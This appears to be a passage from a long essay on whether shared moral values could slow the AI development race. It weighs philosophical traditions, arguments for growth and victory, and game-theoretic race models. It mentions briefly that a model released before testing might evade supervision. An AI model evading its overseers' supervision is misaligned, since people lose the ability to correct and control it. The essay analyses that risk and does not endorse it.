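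He would replace it with an ethics with many values, in which procedures and participation matter as well as results. Some values can't be measured on a common scale, so a person choosing between teaching and surgery may have no single best option. A patient may not mind whether a person or a machine accurately diagnoses their cancer, but a defendant sentenced by a robot judge loses something even if the sentence is fairer. If a government made everyone happy by drugging the water supply, they would still not be living well, because a good life partly consists of doing things.

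A lab that looks only at results can persuade itself that it ought to win the race, because it would use AGI better than its rivals. On Tasioulas's view, which also values procedure and participation, even a benevolent winner would have made a decision that belonged to other people too. The common good principle could not provide this objection to a lab that races from unselfish motives.

But his pluralism makes a shared value harder to state. If no single value outranks all the others, rivals could at most share the conviction that growth doesn't.

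Tasioulas draws on the European tradition but does not claim that it is the only source of insight. Plato observed that cobblers and shipbuilders overestimated how far their expertise reached, and Tasioulas applies this to AI scientists. This is a fair example of an old tradition helping people understand a new technology, but anyone can assess the argument, and anyone who has worked with experts could have arrived at it.

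### More than one tradition of technology

In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017), the philosopher Yuk Hui questions whether technology is a single thing. He contrasts the view that technology is a human universal, because people everywhere extend their memory and their organs with tools, with the view that it depends on a culture's picture of the cosmos, so that there are as many kinds of technology as there are pictures. Hui argues for plurality and calls each kind a "cosmotechnics", which he defines as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities". That is, the way a people makes things expresses its idea of how the world is ordered and how to live in it.

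His illustration comes from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. A bad butcher hacks through bone and needs a new knife every month, while a good one cuts through tendon and needs a new one every year. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years because he follows the gaps in the animal's body, and he slows down at difficult places to feel for where to cut. A duke who hears this says he has learned how to live. Pao Ding cares more about the *Dao*, the way of things, than about skill or a better blade. The story is an appealing picture of pacing, but Pao Ding has no competitor trying to finish before him.

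Hui argues that China reaches an impasse if it relies on Heidegger's Western history of technology, because it has no Greek beginning to go back to. Heidegger wrote in his notebooks that science and technology are necessarily "international", whereas thinking needs a particular home and people. He thus held that the solution had to come from Europe, even though the problem had spread beyond it. Yet Hui keeps more of Heidegger than he rejects. He wants every non-European culture to work out its own history of making things and to take over modern technology from there, so he too ties the remedy to an origin, though he denies that there is only one.

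It is unclear what this would mean in practice. In the interview *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, the editor Nathan Gardels remarked to Hui that Chinese cosmotechnics so far seemed to consist of "CRISPR babies and the surveillance state" (the babies were children whose genes a Chinese scientist had edited). Hui replied that better surveillance algorithms and faster phone networks belong to a single worldwide technological culture, and that the deeper question was whether Chinese thought could supply a new idea of progress. He offered no design. His best modern example is traditional Chinese medicine, but its aim of harmony within the body doesn't show whether its treatments work.

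Hui weakens the claim that only Europe could supply the value. He also suggests another way a race could end. If developers wanted different enough things, being overtaken would matter less to them. But American and Chinese developers currently build similar models with similar methods and compare them on many of the same tests.

### Agreeing for different reasons

In a 2016 book discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Technology and the Virtues*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls for a "technomoral virtue ethic of global scope" and draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to build it. *Shannon Vallor's Technomoral Virtues* explains that Vallor finds what these traditions share and bases on it a set of virtues, or character traits acquired by practice, suited to modern technology. These include honesty, self-control, humility and courage.

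The traditions agree more about how people become good than about the purpose of being good. All three recommend practice, self-examination and close attention to the situation. But Aristotle aims at the flourishing of a citizen, Confucians start from the family and its duties, and Buddhists seek release from suffering and deny that there is a lasting self. These differences may not matter much to a lab, because an engineer who thinks a launch is reckless needs the courage to say so but doesn't need a theory of the self. The greater difficulty is that character takes years to form and is hard for a rival to observe.

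In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American political philosopher John Rawls argued that a free society does not need its members to share a religion or philosophy. They can accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons, which he called an "overlapping consensus". The same could happen with the rule from the example of the unfinished safety test, that a lab will not release a model before checking whether it evades supervision. A Catholic could accept it for the sake of human dignity, a Confucian because people in charge are responsible for those in their care, a Buddhist to avoid doing harm, and a utilitarian because the expected losses from skipping the check are too high.

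Something like this happened in 1948, when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, argued against deriving the rights from God or nature, and the text names neither as their source. Delegates who disagreed about why people have rights could therefore vote for the same list. Many of the governments that voted for it have since violated those rights, so this kind of consensus evidently isn't enough to make governments comply.

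Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other on those terms, and either would have imposed its faith if it had grown strong enough. The distinction matters in AI because the lead can change within months. A lab that accepts a limit only because it is behind will drop it after getting ahead, when a lab that accepts it on moral grounds still has a reason to keep it.

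Tasioulas doubts that Rawls can set the deeper questions aside. The claim that we should respect reasonable disagreement is itself a moral position that someone has to defend. Rawls also had in mind citizens of one democracy, who share courts and a constitution, while American and Chinese developers have no such common institutions. They could probably agree more easily on narrow rules about testing than on broad aims. For example, an official in Beijing and a liberal in Washington may both want people to stay in control of AI but disagree about which people should have that control.

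The presence of developers in both countries also weakens the original argument, because the rivals who would have to share the value include Chinese companies. If the value must come from Europe and Chinese developers can adopt it, then people do respond to values from outside their own tradition, and it is hard to see why Europeans could learn nothing from Zen. If Chinese developers cannot adopt it, developers in the two countries will have no shared value. And if modern technology has by now made everyone an insider, as a defender might say, then Confucian and Buddhist engineers are insiders too, and their traditions count as much as any other.

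Values do pass from one tradition to another. China's ruling party takes its official philosophy from Karl Marx, a German. In the 1940s Heidegger wrote in a notebook that China would become "free" for technology only if communism came to power there. Hui recounts that in 1957 Mao Zedong proposed the slogan that China should catch up with the United Kingdom and outstrip the United States. The American government's 2025 plan for "Winning the Race" rests on a very different philosophy, so people can evidently agree on hurrying for different reasons, too.

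## The case that growth or victory is already the higher value

Developers can also hurry for moral reasons. Some people who reject the call for a value above growth think growth is the highest practical aim, because everything else people care about depends on it. Others say the same about victory over an authoritarian rival. If either group is right, a lab that slows down for a supposedly higher value is making a moral mistake.

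### Growth as a moral aim

The economist Tyler Cowen makes the most careful argument for growth in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). *Stubborn Detachment* (2019), a critical review in Current Affairs, quotes the book's thesis that "our strongest obligations are to contribute to sustainable economic growth" and to support the spread of civilisation, ahead of massive redistribution.

Cowen starts from compound growth. An economy that grows by 1% a year is 2.7 times its original size after a century (1.01^100), while one that grows by 2% is 7.2 times its original size (1.02^100). The difference is hard to notice in a single year, but after a century it makes the faster economy nearly three times as large as the slower one. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Cowen compares a healthy economy to the Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop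 that produces more of itself forever. People seldom lose useful ideas, so each generation can build on the last one's gains.

Most of those gains go to people who are not born yet, so Cowen also has to show that they matter. Economists often discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. That makes sense for a company's cash flow, but discounting lives at 5% a year makes the deaths of eight billion people 500 years from now count for less than a single death today. Cowen therefore gives wellbeing the same weight whenever it occurs.

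He values growth because it supports many other values, including longer lives, art and liberty, so a person who ranks compassion first has reason to want it too. He treats pursuing growth as a rule that people should follow even when an exception looks attractive, and only human rights override it.

Growth has a strong record. The writer Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that through most of history only half of children survived to the age of 15, compared with 96% today. But Cowen's argument is about whole economies over centuries, so it gives very little moral support to a lab that releases a model three weeks before its rival. The lab may win customers and even the lead, while the economy gains at most three weeks' use of a slightly better model.

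### What "sustainable" rules out

The duty is to maximise *sustainable* growth, and growth cannot be sustained if civilisation destroys itself. Cowen told Wiblin that earlier drafts had much more on existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent collapse), but he cut it because other books covered it. The Cato Institute's review, *Stubborn Attachments*, criticises him for leaving "sustainability" largely undefined.

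To see roughly what the condition implies, suppose the world could lower its chance of a permanent catastrophe by giving up one year of growth. At 2% growth, everyone afterwards would be about 2% poorer. If wellbeing rises in proportion to income, the sacrifice is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. But Cowen guesses that life can become only about twice as good as it is now. If wellbeing soon levels off there and civilisation lasts a thousand years, losing a year of growth lowers total future wellbeing by about one part in two thousand, so a cut of about 0.05 percentage points is enough to justify it. Pausing only AI would sacrifice less growth, because the rest of the economy would keep growing.

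So the case for growth still holds if there is a small chance of catastrophe, but it no longer supports haste without an estimate of how much risk the haste adds. Cowen would answer that growth usually makes societies safer, because poor countries get conquered or fail to cope with drought, while rich ones can afford to defend themselves. He also doubts that anyone could stop safely, telling Wiblin that "we can't just slam the brakes on the car". But he accepts that if civilisation is likely to end soon, "it's not about growth maximization". Economists have modelled the relation between growth and safety, with mixed results. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that faster growth can improve long-run survival by shortening the period in which people can build doomsday technologies but can't yet afford much protection. Charles Jones found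 that it can be right to restrain growth, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more reason to stay alive.

### Lives lost to delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes no such concession in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he declares that "everything good is downstream of growth". His list of enemy ideas includes "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "sustainability", the last of which is the condition on which Cowen's argument depends.

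Andreessen also denies that good values could coordinate an industry. Borrowing from the economist David Friedman, he writes that people do things for others out of love, money or force, and that love doesn't scale. Markets, he argues, work even when nobody means well. He cites an estimate by William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and the rest goes to society. This is a good answer to the view that profit and public benefit are opposites. However, a company that captures a small share of its product's benefits may also bear only a small share of the harm, in which case the market rewards too little care.

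Marc Andreessen's most serious charge is that slowing AI would kill people whom faster medicine could have saved, which he calls "a form of murder". If failing to develop a cure were murder, everyone who spends money on anything but medical research would be guilty. But the deaths still matter, and Bostrom puts the toll from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year.

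Bostrom, who proposed the common good principle in 2014, now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everybody immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

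(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, so the limit depends heavily on what superintelligence could do for medicine.

The calculation counts only people who already exist, so it gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". The comparison to surgery also leaves out consent, because a patient chooses for one person while a lab would be choosing for everyone. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the acceleration he thinks Bostrom is defending "abhorrent", even though, at 58, he could expect to benefit from faster medical progress.

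Bostrom's more detailed models give racing only limited support. In them, launching at once is usually best when the initial risk is low. When the risk is higher and waiting would make the launch safer, the best delay is typically a few years. In many cases the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A lab with a rival close behind can't easily take that pause, so developers who accept Bostrom's reasoning still need a way to pause together.

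Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, weighs delay against extinction risk in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay for a cut of one point, because he thinks the longer delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. Bostrom's daily figure gives a lower toll of about 620 million, still far more than the 80 million deaths we should expect from a 1% chance of losing eight billion people. On the same figures, a one-year delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it cut the risk by about 0.8 points.

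These calculations assume that AI would have prevented all of the deaths straight away. Barnett himself stresses that medical progress needs manufacturing and delivery as well as discovery. MRI scanners, for example, had to wait for an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale. If bottlenecks like that are what hold medicine back, delaying better AI by a year would lead to fewer additional deaths than the total number of people who die in a year.

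After an activist called him a traitor for co-founding the startup, Barnett also complained that slowing AI has become a "sacred" value for many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Some others in the movement thought the activist's attack was unreasonable. Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to trade it against anything else. Andreessen's refusal to accept any deceleration seems at least as sacred.

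Barnett's more important claim is that the case for a pause rests on weak evidence. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI is improving in the same way and that a pause would mostly interrupt the process. This is a fair challenge to anyone who asks for a delay without estimating how much risk it would remove. But learning from an accident requires someone to survive and investigate it, so aviation offers little guidance about an accident that leaves no one to do so. One reader replied to Barnett that people adapt more easily when change is gradual, which makes learning from use a reason to go slower.

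### Victory as a moral aim

Andreessen also thinks democracies should win. He writes that technologically strong democracies safeguard liberty and peace, while weak ones "lose to their autocratic rivals, making everyone worse off". Cowen similarly thinks many free countries would collapse or fall under foreign control if American growth stopped. Amodei makes the argument more cautiously, combining it with a call for pacing.

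In the argument from victory, unlike the argument from growth, a developer's position relative to its rivals matters, so coming second with a perfectly safe system would still count as a defeat.

Growth and victory can also conflict. Wiblin asked Cowen whether people in the 1930s and 1940s should have been glad about the Soviet Union's rapid growth under Stalin. Cowen said it should have worried them but was on balance "a huge plus", because the Soviets stopped the Nazis and many ordinary Soviet people lived better. Chinese AI that raises incomes and cures diseases is good news by that reasoning, but someone who puts a democratic victory first may see it as a threat.

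A duty to keep democracies ahead justifies only some of the racing between AI developers. It gives Anthropic no reason to outrun OpenAI, because both are American. It does give both a reason to stay ahead of Chinese developers, but they can use part of their lead to be careful. A country that is six months ahead can use three of them for testing and still be first, so how much care it can take depends largely on the size of its lead. A company or government with sole control of superintelligence could also threaten liberty from inside a democracy. Anyone who wants democracies to win because they protect liberty therefore values liberty more than winning, and may sometimes have to hold back to protect it.

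### A grand value that drives the race

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make the opposite criticism in a 2024 paper, arguing that the people building AGI already share a grand value. In their view, the race to build AGI emerged from the movement that holds this value, as Torres writes in *TESCREAL*.

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds. Extropians and Cosmists want new kinds of minds to spread through space. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and Rationalists try to improve the way people reason. The other two schools are effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermists believe that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

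According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), Gebru and Torres read the writings of the movement's leading figures, used investigative reporting to find out who funded it, and studied the history of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They trace the seven schools back to eugenics through transhumanism. They also find that the schools combine a promise of utopia with a fear of apocalypse, since AGI could solve every problem if it shares our values or destroy us if it does not.

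Both hope and fear about AGI can be reasons to build it. If AGI will lead to either paradise or extinction, who builds it matters enormously, and each founder can conclude that it should be them. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 as a counterweight to Google's DeepMind, and former OpenAI staff who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Both times, concern about AI added a competitor. Two labs that share the same highest value can race harder because of it, unless that value also makes them care less about which of them builds AGI first.

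Gebru and Torres add that talk of existential safety helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm their products already do. They also argue that nobody can design proper tests for a system meant to do everything, and would prefer researchers to build systems with well-defined uses.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". Brennan grants that the label brings out assumptions insiders rarely notice, but objects that Torres mistakes the shared premises of a debate for a single creed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen, who wants no delay, both think that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan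 thinks the real disagreement is about facts, such as how soon AI could become dangerous. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who favour a left-wing futurism, are harsher: the title of their essay on the subject, which Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) links to, begins "Conspiracy Theories".

Surveys also suggest that AI researchers as a whole don't share a creed. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers on language technology split almost exactly in half over the importance of AGI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 42% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and safety researchers were much less likely to agree than academics and engineers. These results don't refute Gebru and Torres, who make their case mainly about the labs' founders and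 funders and acknowledge that many people working on AGI hold other views.

Money is a simpler explanation of the race today, since Meta and Microsoft can want a share of the AI market without any theory of utopia. The thesis is more useful for explaining why anybody founded an AGI lab in 2010 or 2015, when that market did not exist.

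## The case that incentives defeat values

If money is enough to explain the race, better values may not stop it. People who hold this view argue that even a well-meaning company that gives up an advantage to uphold a value will either drop the value or lose its place to a company that never held it.

### Competition as a filter

The best-known version of the argument is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He took the name of the ancient god from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for systems that everybody hates but nobody can leave.

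One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so if none of them filters its waste, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who then switches the filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. Once 400 farmers have switched theirs off, they earn $600 each, and those still filtering earn $300. The farmers then draw up a pact to filter, but one of them refuses to sign, and the others start to envy the $999 he earns.

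Switching off the filter gains its owner $299 and costs the other farmers $999 in total, so a farmer who values a neighbour's dollar at 30 cents or more will leave it on. But Alexander's argument also covers farmers who can't be tempted. Farms without filters have more money to expand and buy out their neighbours, so people who don't filter may end up owning the lake's farms even if nobody has changed their mind. In a passage that *Notes From Moloch* reprints, he writes that competitors who keep the value are "outcompeted and replaced by the less scrupulous". The survivors then have no more of an advantage over one another than before, and the value is gone.

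An AI lab that delays a model earns less, so it can buy less computing capacity for the next one. If two labs start with equal capacity, and the careful one doubles its capacity every year while the careless one multiplies its own by 2.2, the careless lab will have 1.6 times as much after five years. The careful lab's survival depends on how many customers and investors insist on the leader. Anthropic's history counts against the simplest version of this argument, because it was founded by people who wanted more attention to safety and is now one of the two front-runners. However, it has also revised its policy on when it would hold back.

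Alexander accepts that spare resources, physical limits and the need to please customers have so far protected many values. He expects advancing technology to weaken all three, leaving coordination as the remaining protection. He ultimately hopes for what he calls a "Gardener", an entity that pursues human values and is strong enough to end the competition. Readers persuaded by this argument have reason both to fear the race and to try to win it.

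The AI researcher Beren Millidge replied to Alexander in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. He said that plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, yet no super-plankton has taken over the ocean. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it. Human kindness, loyalty and fairness also evolved under competition, because groups whose members cooperated beat people who fought alone. Millidge was talking about a future with many competing AI systems, and he thought cooperative values would evolve only under certain conditions. For example, they may not evolve if one competitor is far stronger than the rest, because it has less need of allies.

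His argument works well for values that help their holder. A lab with a reputation for honesty can sign customers and hire staff more easily, so competition may well preserve honesty. But most of the benefit of restraint goes to other people, so it survives competition only if others can see and reward it, or if they punish its absence.

### An insider's account

Christopher Olah, who leads Anthropic's research into what happens inside its models, described these pressures at the presentation of Pope Leo's encyclical in May 2026. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026), he said that every frontier lab, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the need to stay commercially viable and at the front of research, geopolitics, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride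 and ambition". However sincere the people in the labs are, he said, "we will always be influenced by those incentives".

This is a weaker claim than Alexander's, because an influence can be resisted. It is also more credible than most testimony from inside the industry, since Olah admitted that his own company's good intentions are not enough of a safeguard. He asked for critics who aren't subject to those incentives to tell the labs when they are failing. Such critics can embarrass a lab, but they can't see its unreleased models or hold back a launch unless somebody gives them that power, as Leo's encyclical proposes.

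Olah also reported that Anthropic had found that leaders from many religious and cultural traditions shared the conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". This agreement is real, but the statement takes the technology's arrival for granted, and a lab could sincerely accept it without slowing down.

### A model with values in it

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of a race to the first powerful AI. It is useful here because it includes the teams' feelings about one another, so we can calculate what a change of heart would achieve. It works as follows:

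1. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

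*e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Teams that all cared more about AI arriving safely than about winning would have an enmity close to 0.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and let *d* be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can accept defeat. The leader's AI then works with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the runner-up, so accepting defeat has an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the runner-up must make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worthwhile if

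*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*

In Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, if both teams start out fully safe, the runner-up cuts its precautions to get ahead, the leader cuts its own to recover the lead, and so on until the leader's safety falls to *d*/*e*. At that level, the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. The leader has no reason to go lower, because it is already winning and further cuts would only make a disaster more likely. If *d*/*e* is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe from the start.

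For example, suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the runner-up gets 0.3 by accepting defeat and about 0.4 by overtaking, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. The table gives the leader's safety for other cases.

| Enmity | Dead heat | Lead of 0.05 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.5 |
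|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **0.5** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **0.2** | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### What a partly shared value achieves

With a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%, and reducing it to 0.2 removes the danger. So if one rival is well ahead, the rivals can avoid disaster without giving up all their enmity. They only have to reduce it to the size of the lead.

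When two labs are level, any enmity above zero leads to no safety at all. Whichever lab is behind can get ahead by giving up a little safety. It loses almost nothing by doing so, so even a faint preference for winning is enough to persuade it. Its rival has the same incentive, and neither has a reason to stop until no precautions are left. In this model, two labs that cared a great deal about safety and only slightly about being first would behave like two labs that hated each other. This is the most serious result for anyone who hopes that a shared value will stop the AI race, because Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in November 2026.

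It also matters which team holds the value. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. Suppose the leader has no enmity, its rival has an enmity of 1, and the lead is 0.2. The leader still cuts its safety to 0.2, because it can always win a little more safely than its less capable rival could. The leader correctly believes that its rival's victory would be worse for the world, but acting on that belief still leads to an 80% chance of disaster.

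Such a leader would do better to leave the race, if it could. Its rival would then have no competitors and nothing to gain from taking risks, so it would build its AI with complete safety. The clause in OpenAI's charter about assisting a project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does follows similar logic. This logic holds only if no third team would take the leader's place.

### What rivals know, and how many there are

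Labs rarely know exactly how far ahead they are. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. The second case is less strange than it sounds, because a lab may know how many chips and researchers it has without knowing how hard the remaining problems are. For two teams and a *µ* of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

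| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **0.2** | 0% | 44% | 19% |

The race is safest when no team knows where it stands. A team without that knowledge can't tell whether a small cut in safety will put it in front, so the cut improves its chance of winning only slightly and makes a disaster more likely if it does win. With two teams, these effects balance at a safety of *µ*/(2*e*), so an enmity of 0.5 is low enough for complete safety. A partly shared value is therefore much more effective when nobody knows who is ahead.

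Private knowledge is more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. Even as enmity approaches zero, the chance of disaster in the middle column falls only to about one in three, because the teams' scores bunch together as they take more care, and a tiny cut in care is again enough to overtake a rival. If capability counts for much more than risk-taking (a high *µ*), private knowledge becomes safer than public knowledge, because a weak team then rarely wins.

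Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. When all teams know one another's capability, going from two teams to four raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 80% at an enmity of 1, and from 42% to 61% at 0.5. This is because the top two of four teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

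The finding about ignorance suggests that labs should keep their progress secret. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms that care only about profit decide at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits.

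Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development. If the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is, is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these limits, either can persist. For instance, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

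So incentives alone can favour restraint if the danger is great enough and the firms recognise it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could similarly lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In the range where both outcomes are stable, the firms are in something like an assurance game, and a shared value could help them settle on the better outcome. Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

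Secrecy does harm in this model because each firm holds back partly for fear that cheating will make its rival start racing. The longer a firm can hide a new AI system, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing may therefore last only if firms reveal their systems quickly enough. Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other. Real labs watch each other's releases for years, so the newer result is probably a better guide to most of the race. The older result may apply near the end, if a lab ever believes that the next system will decide the winner.

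### Caring about harm and caring about winning

A shared value could make labs care more about the danger they create, or less about which of them wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that can be used to compare these two effects. In it, three labs develop AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing capacity to devote to making its models more capable. Each races because arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and because it counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds for the three labs combined.

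| What the labs take into account | Computing spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize, and a third of the danger each adds | 50% | 75% |
| The prize, and all the danger each adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and a third of the danger | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common pace that is best for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents the calculations as illustrations, so the comparison is more informative than the percentages. Making every lab feel responsible for the harm it might do to the others helps a great deal, but removing the reward for being first helps more. Morally, labs would need to care less about winning as well as worry more about catastrophe. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest for the prize explains less of the difference between racing and coordination.

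If a single lab adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry benefits much less than it would from a rule for everybody. According to Gan, a voluntary pledge by all three labs to go slowly would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

### When norms spread

These models treat each lab as a calculating player. In evolutionary models, players instead copy whoever seems to be doing well, so a norm spreads if the players who follow it prosper. This is a mathematical version of Alexander's filter, and it doesn't always remove the norm.

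*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) examines why so many ethical guidelines for AI, at least 84 by one count, seemed to have so little effect. It simulates a population of 100 researchers in groups of up to 20. Researchers who follow a norm give up a share of what they have. If too few members of a group follow it, everyone in the group risks a loss. From time to time, a researcher compares results with another and may copy that person's behaviour.

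Following the norm benefits you only if your group would have failed without you. If the expected loss from failure is half of what you have and following the norm means giving up a tenth, you need at least a 20% chance of making the difference. You always make the difference in a group of one but almost never in a very large group, so people in large groups who ignore the norm come out ahead and others copy them. LaCroix and Mohseni find that people are most likely to follow norms when doing so means giving up little, groups are small, people think failure would be severe, and success doesn't require nearly everyone to take part.

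Frontier labs meet some of these conditions. They are few, and their leaders say that failure could be catastrophic. But slowing down requires a large sacrifice, and if one defector can restart the race, every lab has to cooperate. LaCroix and Mohseni also advise against combining many proposals in one document, since each extra demand gives somebody a reason to stay out. The Asilomar conference adopted 23 principles at once. LaCroix and Mohseni also suggest that exaggerating the danger may do less harm than understating it. That is doubtful in AI, because fear of what others might build has already led people to found new labs.

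Critics doubt that agreement alone changes conduct. They point to medicine, where guidelines have often failed to change practice even when doctors agreed with them. This casts some doubt on Andrew Ng's hope that AI practitioners could trust one another as doctors do.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied promises in the same idealised race that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* later tested on people. Let *s* be how many times faster a team moves when it skips precautions. If the probability that a team skipping precautions loses everything in an accident is below 1 − 1/*s*, both teams do better on the whole by taking the risk. Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), teams learn to be careful without any help. When *s* is 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between the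 limits, everyone would be better off being careful, but recklessness spreads.

Han and colleagues then let teams promise each other to be careful. Through much of the dilemma zone, the most successful type of team keeps its promise to a partner who also promises, rushes if the partner refuses, and punishes a partner who cheats. Punishment slows the cheat down but also harms the punisher somewhat, and it works best when it harms the cheat much more. When it harms both equally, teams that promise to be careful and then rush can survive in the population. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results.

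In this model, teams are free not to promise, and nobody punishes those who openly take risks, which avoids suppressing useful experiments when the danger is low. However, an accident hurts only the team that took the risk. If it could also hurt the public, as an AI catastrophe would, recklessness would be best for everyone in fewer cases. Teams that do make a commitment are also bound by it. A frontier lab's public promise usually carries no penalty for breaking it, so the result supports contracts between labs more than it supports the promises they have made so far.

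### What the models leave out

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models of AI development for focusing on winner-takes-all races and neglecting social context. In the 2013 model, one team builds one AI, which either works or causes a disaster. Real labs sell competing products at the same time. They could learn from an accident short of disaster, or it could lead to regulation. The models also mostly treat taking care as a disadvantage, even though reliability can attract customers.

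Each lab in these models is also a single decision-maker, with no engineers who might refuse to work on a launch and no board that might accept a delay. The models can therefore estimate what would follow if a value lowered enmity, but not how likely it is to do so. They also keep enmity fixed, when in practice it might fall as rivals come to know each other or rise as the prize gets closer.

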